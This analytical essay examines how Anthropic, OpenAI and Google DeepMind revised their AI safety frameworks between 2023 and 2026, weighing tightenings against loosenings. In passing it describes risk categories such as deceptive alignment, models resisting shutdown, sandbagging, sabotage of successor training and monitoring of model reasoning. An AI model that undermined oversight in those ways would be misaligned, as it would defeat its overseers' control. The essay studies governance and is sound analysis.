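The last two rows matter most for catastrophic risks. If dropping a sound rule can lose 100 and fixing a wrong one still gains only 10, even the reviewer isn't good enough and the rule should stay fixed. But a rule can also be wrong because it misses a danger, and then correcting it may prevent a catastrophe too. So there is much more reason to block changes that save the developer trouble than changes that add a missing risk.

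Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar conclusion more formally. A central bank knows things about the economy that the public doesn't, which is a reason to give it discretion, but it is also tempted to create surprise inflation. The best amount of discretion shrinks, sometimes to none, as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the private information. Their solution is a cap on inflation, below which the bank can set inflation freely.

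The small model assumes that a developer forbidden to revise a rule will obey it, but the developer might break it instead. Helfer warns that treaties can end in widespread violations when their exits are too hard to use, and GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. If the developer would break the rule anyway, the model overstates how much forbidding revision protects the public. The model also leaves out the early reliance that worried Kydland and Prescott, and including it would count against free revision.

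### How much timing reveals about motive

An outsider who can't observe a developer's motives may look at when it revised its framework. A developer that loosens a threshold a week before a model crosses it appears to be escaping its commitment, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how likely that is.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 changes are opportunistic, meaning that the developer makes them to avoid a duty, and the other 70 are honest. Suppose also that 60% of opportunistic changes come late, just before the rule would bind, against 20% of honest ones. Then 18 opportunistic changes and 14 honest ones come late. A late change is therefore opportunistic with probability 18/32, or about 0.56. Lateness has nearly doubled the suspicion, from 30% to 56%, but an observer who condemned every late change would still be wrong 44% of the time. (Among changes that don't come late, 12 of 68 are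 opportunistic, or about 18%.)

The 20% figure for honest changes is probably too low. Until a model comes near a threshold, staff have little reason to ask what the threshold means or whether the test can detect it. When they must apply it to a real model, with a release depending on the answer, they discover that a term is ambiguous or that the test measures the wrong skill. Some frameworks, such as Magic's, also call for a review at about that time. If half of all honest changes come late, 35 honest changes join the 18 opportunistic ones, and the probability that a late change is opportunistic is only 34%. If honest and opportunistic changes are equally likely to be late, timing does not help distinguish them.

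Whether a change loosens or tightens the rule adds some information. Suppose that 95% of late opportunistic changes loosen the rule, while half of late honest ones do. With the original figures, about 17 opportunistic changes and 7 honest ones would be late and loosen the rule, so a change of this kind has a 71% probability of being opportunistic. That is high enough to justify asking hard questions, but it doesn't prove opportunism.

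The timing of a revision would also become less informative if people judged developers by it. A company that expected late changes to look suspicious could loosen an inconvenient threshold a year early, when no model was near it and few people were watching. An opportunistic developer with good forecasts of its own models would then look more honest than a careful one that found a real mistake the first time it used the rule.

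## What did revisions change between 2023 and 2025?

By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used their revision clauses to add dangers missing from their first frameworks, such as AI that speeds up AI research and AI that resists human control. They had also relaxed existing duties, in one case eight days before the duty first applied. Anthropic and OpenAI left some of these changes out of their published lists of revisions.

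When a developer changes a number, readers can easily tell whether the rule was tightened or loosened. But when it replaces a number with a judgement, the new rule may be stricter or weaker depending on who judges. Such a change is a loosening if it lets the developer do something the old rule clearly forbade, and is otherwise mixed or neutral.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Version 1.0 of the RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

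Anthropic made the second condition unusually precise. It listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, including writing a simple computer worm and planting a backdoor in a language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, or three of the five. If a model met the threshold, Anthropic had to pause training unless its ASL-3 security was already in place.

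Anthropic also had a procedure for false alarms. If it concluded that a test was too strict and the model was safe, it had to write new tests and get the board to approve the changed policy before training could continue. The company could therefore correct a mistaken rule while the rule was holding it back, but it lost training time until it did.

Anthropic expected most updates to be small. The only "substantial loosening" it described was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and publish as much of its case as possible. Anthropic later loosened its commitments, but never on those grounds.

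### The October 2024 rewrite

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) accurately described it as "more flexible and nuanced", but the flexibility mostly benefited Anthropic.

The clearest tightening was a new threshold for AI research. Version 1.0 had mentioned autonomous AI research only in a list of guesses about ASL-4. A model would cross the new threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it could speed up progress enough to fit two years of normal progress into one. Anthropic estimated that "effective compute", a measure combining computing power with better methods, had been growing about 35-fold a year, so two years of normal growth would be roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic added the threshold because rapid advances could outpace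 its ability to evaluate new risks.

Anthropic loosened the threshold for autonomy. Under version 1.0, a model that passed three of the five sample tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, the same ability was only a "checkpoint", which called for more tests and a progress update. Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, "or be close to meeting" it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. The company said it had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more, and no longer believed that this level of ability required ASL-3. This explanation is credible because Anthropic had called the tasks placeholders from the start.

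The move away from prespecified tests had mixed effects. Staff now designed the tests, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what the results meant. The change also removed the old procedure for false alarms and the pause that came with it. But Anthropic took on the burden of proof. Its duties under version 2.0 began when it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, rather than when the model met the threshold, as in version 1.0. An ambiguous result on tests of a model's ability to help with biological weapons could therefore trigger those duties.

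Critics focused on the loss of precision. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, called the update a step backwards and lowered Anthropic's rating because qualitative descriptions had replaced specific thresholds and safeguards. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion of the new version on the forum LessWrong, complained that practically nothing was now set in advance and that the final decision lay with a chief executive who had strong incentives to release models. Both critics are right that the new policy was hard for outsiders to check, but they give too little weight to the burden of proof, which did the most to bring about stronger safeguards the following spring.

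### Four lapses and the rules that followed

Anthropic's change from a three-month to a six-month testing interval was a limited loosening. The company still had to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The longer interval mattered for slower improvements between large training runs, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Four months of such improvements would have required new tests under the old rule but not under the new one.

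Anthropic disclosed four lapses, including that it ran the round of tests before this change late and that it replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks. In the other two, which were more technical, some tests left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, and tests in one domain were not designed to provide the required safety buffer.

Version 1.0 included a buffer that was meant to let Anthropic's tests raise an alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. Since Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, a model that narrowly passed one round could grow fourfold before the next and still have a margin of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts, because the science of testing could not yet support confident predictions about the right buffer.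 This loosened the written commitment, but the margin Anthropic gave up was one it did not know how to measure.

For three of the four lapses, Anthropic relaxed or removed the rule it had fallen short of. For the fourth, the missing test methods, it began tracking the gaps. The company concluded from its first year that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance. Each relaxation has a decent explanation, and a developer learning honestly would probably have changed some of the same rules. But Anthropic had also found many of its promises inconvenient, and it resolved most of the conflicts in its own favour.

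Anthropic justified the longer interval between tests in the policy's changelog, saying that frequent tests crowded out more thorough ones. It disclosed the missed deadline on a separate web page, so readers had to consult both documents to learn about the change and the missed deadline.

### What the October changelog left out

The changelog for version 2.0 covered the changes Anthropic considered most notable, but it omitted at least two that a critic would want to know about.

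One change concerned rival developers. In a footnote to version 1.0 of its framework, Anthropic refused to count other companies' models as part of the normal background level of risk, so dangerous models elsewhere would not make its own acceptable. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". A footnote to version 2.0 took nearly the opposite position. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

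Anthropic's 2024 revision was a major loosening. Suppose a rival releases, with almost no safeguards, a model that can help amateurs build biological weapons. The 2024 text allowed Anthropic to respond by weakening its own protections, which the 2023 text allowed only in an extreme emergency that Anthropic would handle with governments. By April 2025, within six months of Anthropic's change, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar passages in their frameworks, so all three companies had reserved some freedom to reduce their protections if other developers had weaker ones.

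The other omission was financial preparation for a pause. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to stop training. In version 2.0 it promised to develop procedures for a pause and to prepare internal stakeholders for the possibility, but it no longer mentioned finances. Whatever its procedures, a company whose budget depends on uninterrupted releases will find it much harder to pause.

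Both versions were public, but without a redline, a reader had to compare two long and differently organised documents to find the two changes.

### The promise to plan one level ahead

In 2023 Anthropic promised to keep its safety-level definitions one level ahead of its models, rather than define every future level at once. Before training its first ASL-3 model, it would define the abilities that made a model ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of them. This is a sensible use of a revision clause because the developer admits what it does not know and sets a deadline for finding out.

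Anthropic dropped the promise in stages. In version 2.0, it still said it would add thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards and check a model against them before deployment, but it removed the old deadline, which was before training. In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, it said in the changelog that it would no longer maintain the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It reasoned that dangerous abilities do not develop in clearly separate levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

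That reason supports changing the promise's format more than dropping its deadline. Anthropic could have stopped grouping thresholds into levels and still promised to write a test for each new threshold before training a model likely to approach it. The new commitment did not require it to have the next tests ready.

Anthropic did part of what it had originally promised. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic expected such models to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had yet to specify. The new threshold tightened the policy because the company promised to work out those safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached it.

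The same version split the AI research threshold in two, with mixed effects for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher but would not dramatically speed up progress. In October 2024, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for such a model and expected to require protection against theft by states. After the split, ASL-3 security was enough. But Anthropic now required, rather than only expected to require, a written case that it had reduced the risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals.

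The summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's web page mentioned the new thresholds and the promise to reconsider them, but not the promise that Anthropic had dropped. The company disclosed that loosening in the changelog at the back of the policy, a less convenient place for readers.

### Eight days before ASL-3

Version 2.2 changed one footnote and took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

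The footnote dealt with employees who might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the earlier text, Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It counted insiders as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

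| Employee who tries to steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to the relevant systems and cannot request it; acts alone | Covered | Covered |
| Can request temporary access; acts alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Has lasting access; acts alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Works for a foreign state, but is not highly sophisticated | Covered | Excluded |
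| Works for a foreign state and is highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic called this a minor revision, though the people it excluded were those best placed to steal a model. How minor it was depends on how many employees could obtain access, and the company did not publish that number.

Anthropic gave two reasons. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about many people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. For automated AI research, it worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

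The first reason is better, but it leaves out the possibility that a thief could publish the weights, which would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The second reason leaves out what a thief could do with a model that automates research, such as helping a less careful developer catch up. It also combines badly with the March 2025 changes. In October 2024, Anthropic expected a model that could replace an entry-level researcher to need protection against states. Seven months later, the standard for that model did not have to stop an employee with access to the weights.

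Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of "quietly" lowering its security standard at the last minute to meet it. "Quietly" is somewhat unfair, since Anthropic published the new text, a redline and its reasons, which is more than it did for some larger changes. The suspicion about motive is harder to dismiss, because it's unclear why the footnote had to change that week if Anthropic's security already met the old standard. Greenblatt acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep.

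Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that they were necessary. Its security staff would have been checking actual controls against the written standard that spring, and they could have found a requirement they considered mistaken or one they could not meet.

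Anthropic described its activation of ASL-3 as precautionary because it had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. But it said it could not rule this out, and the burden of proof it had adopted in October 2024 made ASL-3 mandatory in that case. The rewrite that critics had called a retreat therefore required Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards because the result was unclear. A later amendment reduced what one of those safeguards had to cover.

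Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists some controls that would hinder insiders anyway. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Anthropic also promised to keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". This suggests that it still cared about the problem and that its defences were incomplete, but we can't tell from this whether they would have met the standard in force on 13 May.

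### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025. The original tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. The new one tracked three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI loosened its framework by dropping persuasion as a risk category. If it had trained a model that could change people's political beliefs far more effectively than a human campaigner, the 2023 framework would have required it to rate the model's persuasive ability and withhold the model until safeguards lowered the rating to "Medium" or below. Under the 2025 framework, no level of persuasive ability blocked a release.

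OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating misuse such as influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Its new criteria for tracking a danger called for severe harm that was plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because it tends to do harm gradually and is hard to separate from everything else that influences people. But usage rules work mainly after release, by catching people who break them, whereas the old framework could stop a release. They also do little about a model that manipulates users without being asked.

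OpenAI moved several other dangers into a second tier of "research categories", which it would study without setting thresholds that triggered safeguards. These included nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Both moves loosened the framework. OpenAI also used the tier for concerns that the old framework had not listed separately, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests or undermine safeguards. This tightened the framework slightly, because it committed OpenAI to researching those concerns, but not to acting on any particular result.

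OpenAI's list of changes omitted one loosened commitment. In a complaint reported by Fortune, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had promised in 2023 to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. The new framework required such tests only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI still tested versions that rarely refuse requests, so the loss was only partial. But a model trained specifically to help with virology, for example, might reveal abilities that those versions do not, and leaving the change off the list made it harder for anyone to raise that objection.

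### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind's revisions leaned more towards tightening. On 4 February 2025, the company added an approach to "deceptive alignment", the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. It set two levels of a model's ability to reason about how to do this. At the first, the company would use automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the second, monitoring might no longer be enough, and the company said it was still researching what to do. It also recommended a level of security for each of its thresholds. If a model had reached a threshold, an internal governance body had to approve the safety argument for it before general release.

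The February version dropped the first version's separate threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself. Anthropic had downgraded the same danger four months earlier, and OpenAI did so two months later. Either all three had learned that self-copying was a poor measure of danger, or each found it easier to downgrade once another had. Anthropic's explanation supports the first possibility, but the three companies faced the same commercial pressures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had decided independently.

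On 22 September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. It covered models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. The two developers had revised their frameworks in opposite directions on much the same danger, so at least one of them was probably wrong.

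The September version also extended Google DeepMind's approach to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company would now review the safety argument before large-scale internal use as well as before public release. This closed a gap, because such models can cause harm even if no customer uses them.

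### The changes in order

A short gap between a revision and the next major model is weak evidence by itself that the two are connected, because these companies release models so often. If a company released one every 90 days, a revision on a random date would fall in the eight days before a release about 9% of the time. It matters more whether the changed rule applied to the next model. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied the amended security standard. OpenAI released o3 the day after it stopped tracking persuasion, so it no longer had to rate the model for that risk, though nothing suggests that the old rule would have blocked the release.

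| Date and framework | Change | Direction | Next major model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a threshold for AI research | Tightening | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
| | Turns the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint | Loosening | |
| | Replaces fixed tests with a burden of proof on Anthropic | Mixed | |
| | Lengthens the testing interval from three months to six | Loosening | |
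| | Replaces the sixfold safety buffer with informal forecasts | Loosening | |
| | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival lacks them | Loosening | |
| 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind 2 | Adds an approach to deceptive alignment | Tightening | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 1 day later |
| | Drops the separate threshold for self-copying | Loosening | |
| 31 March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tightening | Claude Opus 4, 52 days later |
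| | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosening | |
| | Splits the AI research threshold in two | Mixed | |
| 15 April 2025, OpenAI 2 | Stops tracking persuasion | Loosening | o3 and o4-mini, 1 day later |
| | Moves self-copying and nuclear and radiological weapons to a research tier | Loosening | |
| | Limits the duty to test versions fine-tuned for misuse | Loosening | |
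| | Adds research on models that hide abilities or undermine safeguards | Slight tightening | |
| 14 May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Loosening | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
| 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind 3 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightening | Gemini 3 Pro, 57 days later |
| | Extends its approach to models that resist control | Tightening | |
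| | Reviews large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research | Tightening | |

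## Was Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 a correction or a retreat?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0, dropping the old policy's central promise to stop training and releasing models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Anthropic had good reasons to think this promise was badly designed, and even some of its harshest critics agreed. But it had let people rely on the promise for more than two years, and withdrew it when its leaders thought their models might cross the relevant thresholds within two more years. On balance, the rewrite looks like an honest correction that Anthropic should have made, or at least warned people about, much earlier.

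### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI notes that version 3.0 removed this language. Anthropic replaced it with a two-column table of safeguards. One column lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other lists what it thinks every developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, measures Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

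Anthropic's recommendations for developers can go far beyond its own plans. For models that could help expert-backed teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced groups couldn't misuse or steal the model. It thinks this would probably take security at about RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to send policymakers advice on detecting such threats.

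Suppose Anthropic trains such a model and can't yet protect it from a foreign intelligence service. Under the old policy, it would have had to hold the model back unless a rival's weaker safeguards let it use the escape clause it added in 2024. Under version 3.0, it can proceed with the model and describe the gap in a Risk Report. Its remaining promises to delay models, which version 3.4 keeps, depend on what its competitors do and cover only models that could dramatically speed up research. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals were careless, but now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

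Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, but it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and all references to cyber operations from the framework without explaining why. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have decided these were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and points out that cyber operations had never been a formal category. Even so, the omission looked odd by September, when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic also added a danger it calls high-stakes sabotage, which covers AI systems relied on so heavily that they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

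The main additions concern disclosure. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess all its public models together, along with any internal models that pose significant extra risks. If it goes ahead partly because its models add little to a risk that is already high, it must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. The 2024 escape clause required less explanation.

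For some reports, Anthropic must also hire an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. The reviewer sees an almost unredacted report and may publish criticism of it. This could be the most valuable addition, but no Anthropic model was capable enough to require a review when version 3.0 came out. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the requirement should ideally start earlier, and says the company chose the later start partly for lack of time.

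### Why Anthropic thought the old promise was a mistake

Anthropic mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer study the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

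A pause might still be worthwhile if it persuaded governments to act. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence that could persuade them, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models arrived before such studies could finish. Karnofsky argues that a company that stopped on evidence like this would seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

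Some of the safeguards may also have been impossible. Anthropic cites a RAND report's finding that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect against state-backed attackers within two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic had left most of its higher safety levels undefined, so it could have technically kept the promise by defining them to be easy to meet. It considered this but decided it would undermine the purpose of the policy. Few outsiders would have noticed, so Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing the more embarrassing option.

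Karnofsky also thinks the old policy was making Anthropic worse at judging risk. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down at great cost. He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to get worse.

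The old rules may have misdirected security work too. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic put a lot of effort into its limits on outgoing data. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

He considers the ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks a partial success. They required cooperation from people across the company who had other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the RSP. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had based its old requirements on what would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could meet them.

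The argument about pressure is persuasive, but Anthropic could have acted on it in two ways. It could make an unwelcome finding less burdensome for the company, or it could let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 mostly takes the first approach. Outside reviewers can disagree with Anthropic in public, but their disagreement doesn't oblige it to stop anything. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations do this work yet. That explains why it couldn't hand over the decision in February 2026, but not why it made no promise to do so later.

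### Why the critics felt misled

Many critics didn't want Anthropic to keep the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thought people should be held to account for breaking promises, even when breaking them is right.

The critics object mostly to what Anthropic gained from the promise while it lasted. Habryka wrote in the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3* that, in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees about the RSP, they presented it as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He exempted Karnofsky, whose position he found consistent. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once rebuked a critic for saying the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, and replied that the conditions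 were very clear. After the rewrite, he said he had been describing where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move. That is a fair reading of his words, but someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic would have needed to know both where the lines were and whether they could move.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, asked whether Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. The last charge is the most serious if true, because an employee who feels misled can still resign, while legislators cannot go back and pass a law they put off in 2023. Kydland and Prescott's model describes this danger of relying early on a promise.

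Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, rejected the charge about regulation, saying the company had wanted voluntary commitments to make similar laws more likely. He accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment, and that the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. These admissions are better evidence than the critics' recollections because Thomas defends the new policy.

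The timing is suspicious but hard to interpret. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. A company escaping its commitments might do that, but so might one trying to fix a bad rule before an emergency. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a much worse signal to other developers. That year of preparation makes a sudden commercial motive less likely.

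Anthropic was considering the change for a year while outsiders relied on the old text. Thomas recalls discussions, open to staff, of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2 in March and May without mentioning in either changelog entry that the central promise was in doubt. The company may not have wanted to announce a plan that its board hadn't approved, but a short notice that it was reconsidering the promise would still have helped anyone deciding whether to take a job there or support a law.

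Mowshowitz also objects that under version 3.0 Anthropic can be the first to pass a threshold without the safeguards it recommends. The 2024 escape clause, by contrast, depended on what a rival was doing. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead only partly answers this objection. If it were a few months ahead and unsure how quickly its rivals would catch up, it could still release the first model of its kind without those safeguards. The collective-action argument doesn't fully answer the objection either, because it is strongest when the danger already exists, and a company in that position is creating a new one.

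Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes from an article in TIME, saw the rewrite as a sign that Anthropic was shifting into "triage mode" because its methods for assessing and reducing risk couldn't keep up with its models. He liked the emphasis on public risk reporting but worried that, without a threshold that could halt development, the danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's experience in biology suggests that thresholds don't reliably set off an alarm either, but removing the consequence of crossing them makes one even less likely.

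Karnofsky and Mowshowitz also disagree about how people should react when a company loosens a commitment. Karnofsky wants people to ask whether the change is good, without a strong presumption against it, because he fears that companies will otherwise avoid admitting mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only thing enforcing the promise. His argument is stronger, at least while outsiders have so little access to a company's reasons and evidence. If people judged each change only by the company's explanation, a developer that wrote good explanations could escape its commitments with almost no consequences.

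### GovAI's verdict and the risk of imitation

GovAI's analysis started out negative and became more positive as its authors studied the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so losing its promise to do so worried them less than it worried others. They thought Anthropic had to either pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. They preferred the last option because the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

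This may undervalue a promise that a company is likely to break. GovAI itself says that releasing a model in breach of the old policy would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly attention from regulators. If the company instead admitted in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptable and then justified going ahead, it would probably attract less of both, because it would be following its own rules.

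GovAI also suggests promises that Anthropic could have made without unilaterally slowing down, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level of ability. These would have been a small burden compared with a pause. Anthropic made none of them, which suggests that it gave up more than the collective-action problem required.

GovAI argues that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should also have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. In October, Anthropic gave itself until 15 January 2027 to publish a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development, or explain why it had decided not to.

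GovAI's biggest worry about the rest of the industry is that companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports. It is unclear whether any company has done so. A developer that loosens its framework has little reason to name Anthropic's example as the cause, even if that example made the decision easier. OpenAI's planned rewrite of its Preparedness Framework is an obvious case to watch, though the reason OpenAI gave was that the document was out of date.

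### What happened to the Roadmap's goals

Anthropic replaced many of the old requirements with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which it promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because the company can't reach it. Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The Roadmap has now existed long enough to show what Anthropic does when it has trouble carrying out a plan.

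Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists five goals from February 2026 that the company had taken off the Roadmap by late October. Anthropic marked four as completed or fulfilled and retired the fifth.

| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic had started two by 2 April. It later moved one project's first deadline from 15 May to 30 September, and counted both as complete on that date. |
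| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic finished the report on 29 March and decided in May not to set a follow-up goal. |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic declared the goal fulfilled on 8 July. |
| Find jailbreaks as well as paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic completed this on 6 October 2026. |
| Keep training in line with Claude's Constitution, its statement of the model's principles | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic reworded the goal in July and retired it on 19 October. |

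The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions, each against three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. The original goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, but the comparison used only biological ones. Even so, Anthropic finished almost three months early, after saying in February that it was only moderately confident it would succeed. The result supports Karnofsky's view that a company can work hard towards a public goal without the threat of a pause.

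The security project is a harder test of the rule against lowering goals. It was meant to explore how Anthropic could work under extreme security, for instance on isolated networks. Ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to move staff and money to broader security improvements, which it said would do more for safety. They may well have, and they were the kind of dull work that Karnofsky thought the old RSP had neglected.

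Yet it's hard to say whether Anthropic couldn't reach this goal or chose not to. Companies usually miss deadlines because they put their resources elsewhere, and if that counts as a good reason, the rule forbids very little. In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, but acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description.

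The goal about Claude's Constitution changed the most. In February, Anthropic planned to update the public version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. Suppose it adopted a new internal version on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 August. On a natural reading of the February wording, the public would see the new text by 30 May. Under the July wording, Anthropic could wait until 30 October.

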